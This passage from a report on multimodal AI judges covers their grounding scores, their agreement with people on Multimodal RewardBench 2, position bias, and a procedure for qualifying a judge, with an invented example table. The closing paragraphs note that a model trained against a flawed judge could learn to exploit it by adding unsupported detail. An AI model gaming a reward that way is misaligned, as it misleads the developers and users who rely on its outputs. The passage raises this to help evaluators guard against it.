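| HallusionBench (104) | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
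| MathVista (16) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ScienceQA (22) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The ScienceQA images are maps of the United States with one state highlighted. The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim on all 22 maps, yet none of its verdicts changed when the researchers highlighted a different state. Its scores did fall, from an average of 8.2 to 6.5, but not far enough to cross the threshold for a different verdict. Someone who looked only at the verdict grounding score would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the maps.

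The model is still not a good judge, because its detection rate on the two larger sets was no better than chance and it gave the same score every time on MathVista. The low verdict grounding score was misleading about its use of the maps, but there is little evidence that it used the charts.

The researchers count a combination of judge and image set as such a false alarm when its verdict grounding score is below 0.20 but its detection rate is above 0.50. Six of the 36 combinations qualify. Only two are clear: the one above and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, which has a detection rate of 0.71. The other four have rates between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to 0.50 to distinguish from guessing with samples of 16 to 104 images. They could still be meaningful if the judge often gave both texts the same score, because guessing would then succeed less than half the time.

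The study also shows why a blank image is a poor substitute for a wrong one. The four commercial judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank but only 57% of the time when it belonged to another question. Four open models changed theirs less often with blank images (24%) than with wrong ones (41%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap, with 90% for blank images and 33% for wrong ones. Judges, like the models that write the texts, may react to the blankness itself. But some of the unchanged verdicts on wrong images may be correct, because a claim that is false of one chart is often false of another.

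Khanbayov and Kurban therefore do not accept a comparison with and without the image, like the one behind the image reliance score, as a measure of grounding. Neither their own verdict grounding score nor their detection rate reliably predicted how well eight of the judges picked the correct text from a larger set. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection rate, 0.21, but picked a visually wrong text only 11% of the time, less often than any other judge. Eight judges are too few to establish whether either measure predicts this ability, but an evaluator who needs a judge to pick the best of several texts should test it on that task.

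### How judges compare with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generated images. The fourth, reasoning about images, is the closest to judging whether a text is grounded. The table also includes the judge MJ1 (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026).

| Judge | All four tasks | Reasoning about images |
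|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| MJ1 | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that people scored above 90%. GPT-4o, the judge in CapArena-Auto, did barely better than chance on the reasoning task, and the researchers consider it no longer suitable for evaluating leading models.

How the researchers selected the pairs widens the gap between judges and people. For the tasks with generated images, they had nine models judge every pair in both orders and discarded the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They then discarded pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. This left pairs that people agreed on but that were hard for models. For the reasoning task, a preferred response had to have the right answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted.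 In CapArena, which did not select pairs this way, GPT-4o's agreement with people was only about five percentage points lower than people's agreement with each other.

On the reasoning task, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also biased toward responses with images, a preference that had little to do with accuracy. The models being judged had made these images while working on the problem. When the better response had images and the worse one was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time. When only the worse response had images, it chose correctly 38.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was smaller, at 17.9 points compared with GPT-5's 49.3.

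Judges are also less accurate when comparing two outputs of the same model. For image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. A developer comparing two versions of one system may therefore get less reliable verdicts than the overall accuracy suggests. Taking the majority of nine verdicts improved the GPT and Gemini judges by only about one point and did not improve the Qwen3-VL judges.

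MJ1 uses a similar idea to BIRCH. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks them against its description, and evaluates both responses before scoring them. With only three billion active parameters, it leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, which is too small a margin to mean much, and it trails on the reasoning task. Most of the improvement came from training. Before training, the same steps raised the underlying model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. With 500 pairs per task, either gain could be due to chance.

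Before training, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was right equally often. Kumar and colleagues nearly eliminated this bias by rewarding the model for choosing the same response when they swapped the order. In a separate test, the untrained model's choices were less consistent across the two orders with wrong images than with a blank one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model with a blank image can invent a scene that fits the responses, while one with a wrong image describes a scene that conflicts with them. They acknowledge that a model could in principle choose consistently without using the images.

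Newer judges are not always better. The top accuracy on the first version of the benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), was 72%, but that version used different pairs, so scores on the two versions do not show a trend. On the image-editing part of the second version, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, both below the 73.8% that Hu and colleagues found for the older GPT-5. The two studies may have used different prompts, which can matter as much as the choice of model. RubricRM's own judge, trained for editing tasks, scored 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for MJ1.

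### Qualifying a judge

A general benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge will use the images in a particular evaluation. Testing the judge on the same kinds of images and texts, with the evaluation's exact prompt, is a better guide. The evaluator should set the passing scores beforehand and show the judge every pair in both orders.

1. Collect human votes with and without the images, and have the judge vote in both conditions too. Then compare how far the images move each system's win rate for people and for the judge. If people choose system A 55% of the time without images and 40% with them, a judge that goes from 56% to 54% has missed most of what the images told people.
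2. Plant visual errors. Pair a checked text with a copy that has one false detail, as in the test for human judges, with the same precautions against guessing. When the judge misses an error, ask it directly about that detail, to learn whether it could not see the detail or did not use it.
3. Show wrong images that are similar to the right ones. For each planted error, find or make an image in which the altered text is true and the original is false. The judge should now prefer the altered text. If it doesn't, check that it can read the detail in the new image before concluding that it ignored the image.
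4. Separate the results by which text is richer. Have people who can't see the images decide which text in each pair is more informative. Then report how often the judge agrees with the with-image votes when people preferred the richer text and when they preferred the plainer one. Average the two figures with equal weight.

The human votes in step 1 are an imperfect standard, so someone should check the claims one by one for at least some of the pairs. If the judge's choices differ from the votes but match the claim check, they may be more accurate than the votes.

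Here are invented results for two judges. People preferred the richer text in 400 of the 600 pairs.

| Test | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people, all 600 pairs | 76% | 74% |
| Agrees when people preferred the richer text | 94% | 78% |
| Agrees when people preferred the plainer text | 40% | 66% |
| Average of the two groups | 67% | 72% |
| Prefers the original to the text with a planted error | 58% | 88% |
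| Prefers the altered text when a new image makes it true | 45% | 81% |

Judge X agrees with people slightly more often overall, but Judge Y is better for evaluating grounding. Judge X's rankings mostly follow richness, and it often misses planted errors. If someone used it to reward a model during training, the model would probably learn to add detail whether or not it was true.

The group of pairs in which people preferred the plainer text must be large enough to give a useful result. With 200 pairs, the result has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. If only a fifth of all pairs belong to this group, the evaluator needs 1,000 pairs in total or has to search for more pairs of this kind. Planted errors take less work because they need no votes. With 200 of them, a judge that guesses will score above 57% only about one time in 40.

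A model judge that passes only some of the tests can still be useful. If it detects planted errors but favours rich text, an evaluator could use it to check individual claims and leave the overall comparison to people. If it ranks systems well but is unreliable on individual pairs, an evaluator could use its rankings to select a few systems for human evaluation. People should also judge the pairs for which the model's verdict depends on the order of the texts.

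The trial is valid only for the judge, prompt and kind of text used in it. A new version of the judge may behave differently, and so may the old version when a system's mistakes are harder to spot. The risk is greatest when developers train a system to score well with the judge, because the system can learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to check. People who can see the images should therefore evaluate some of each new system's texts, particularly those the judge rates highly.
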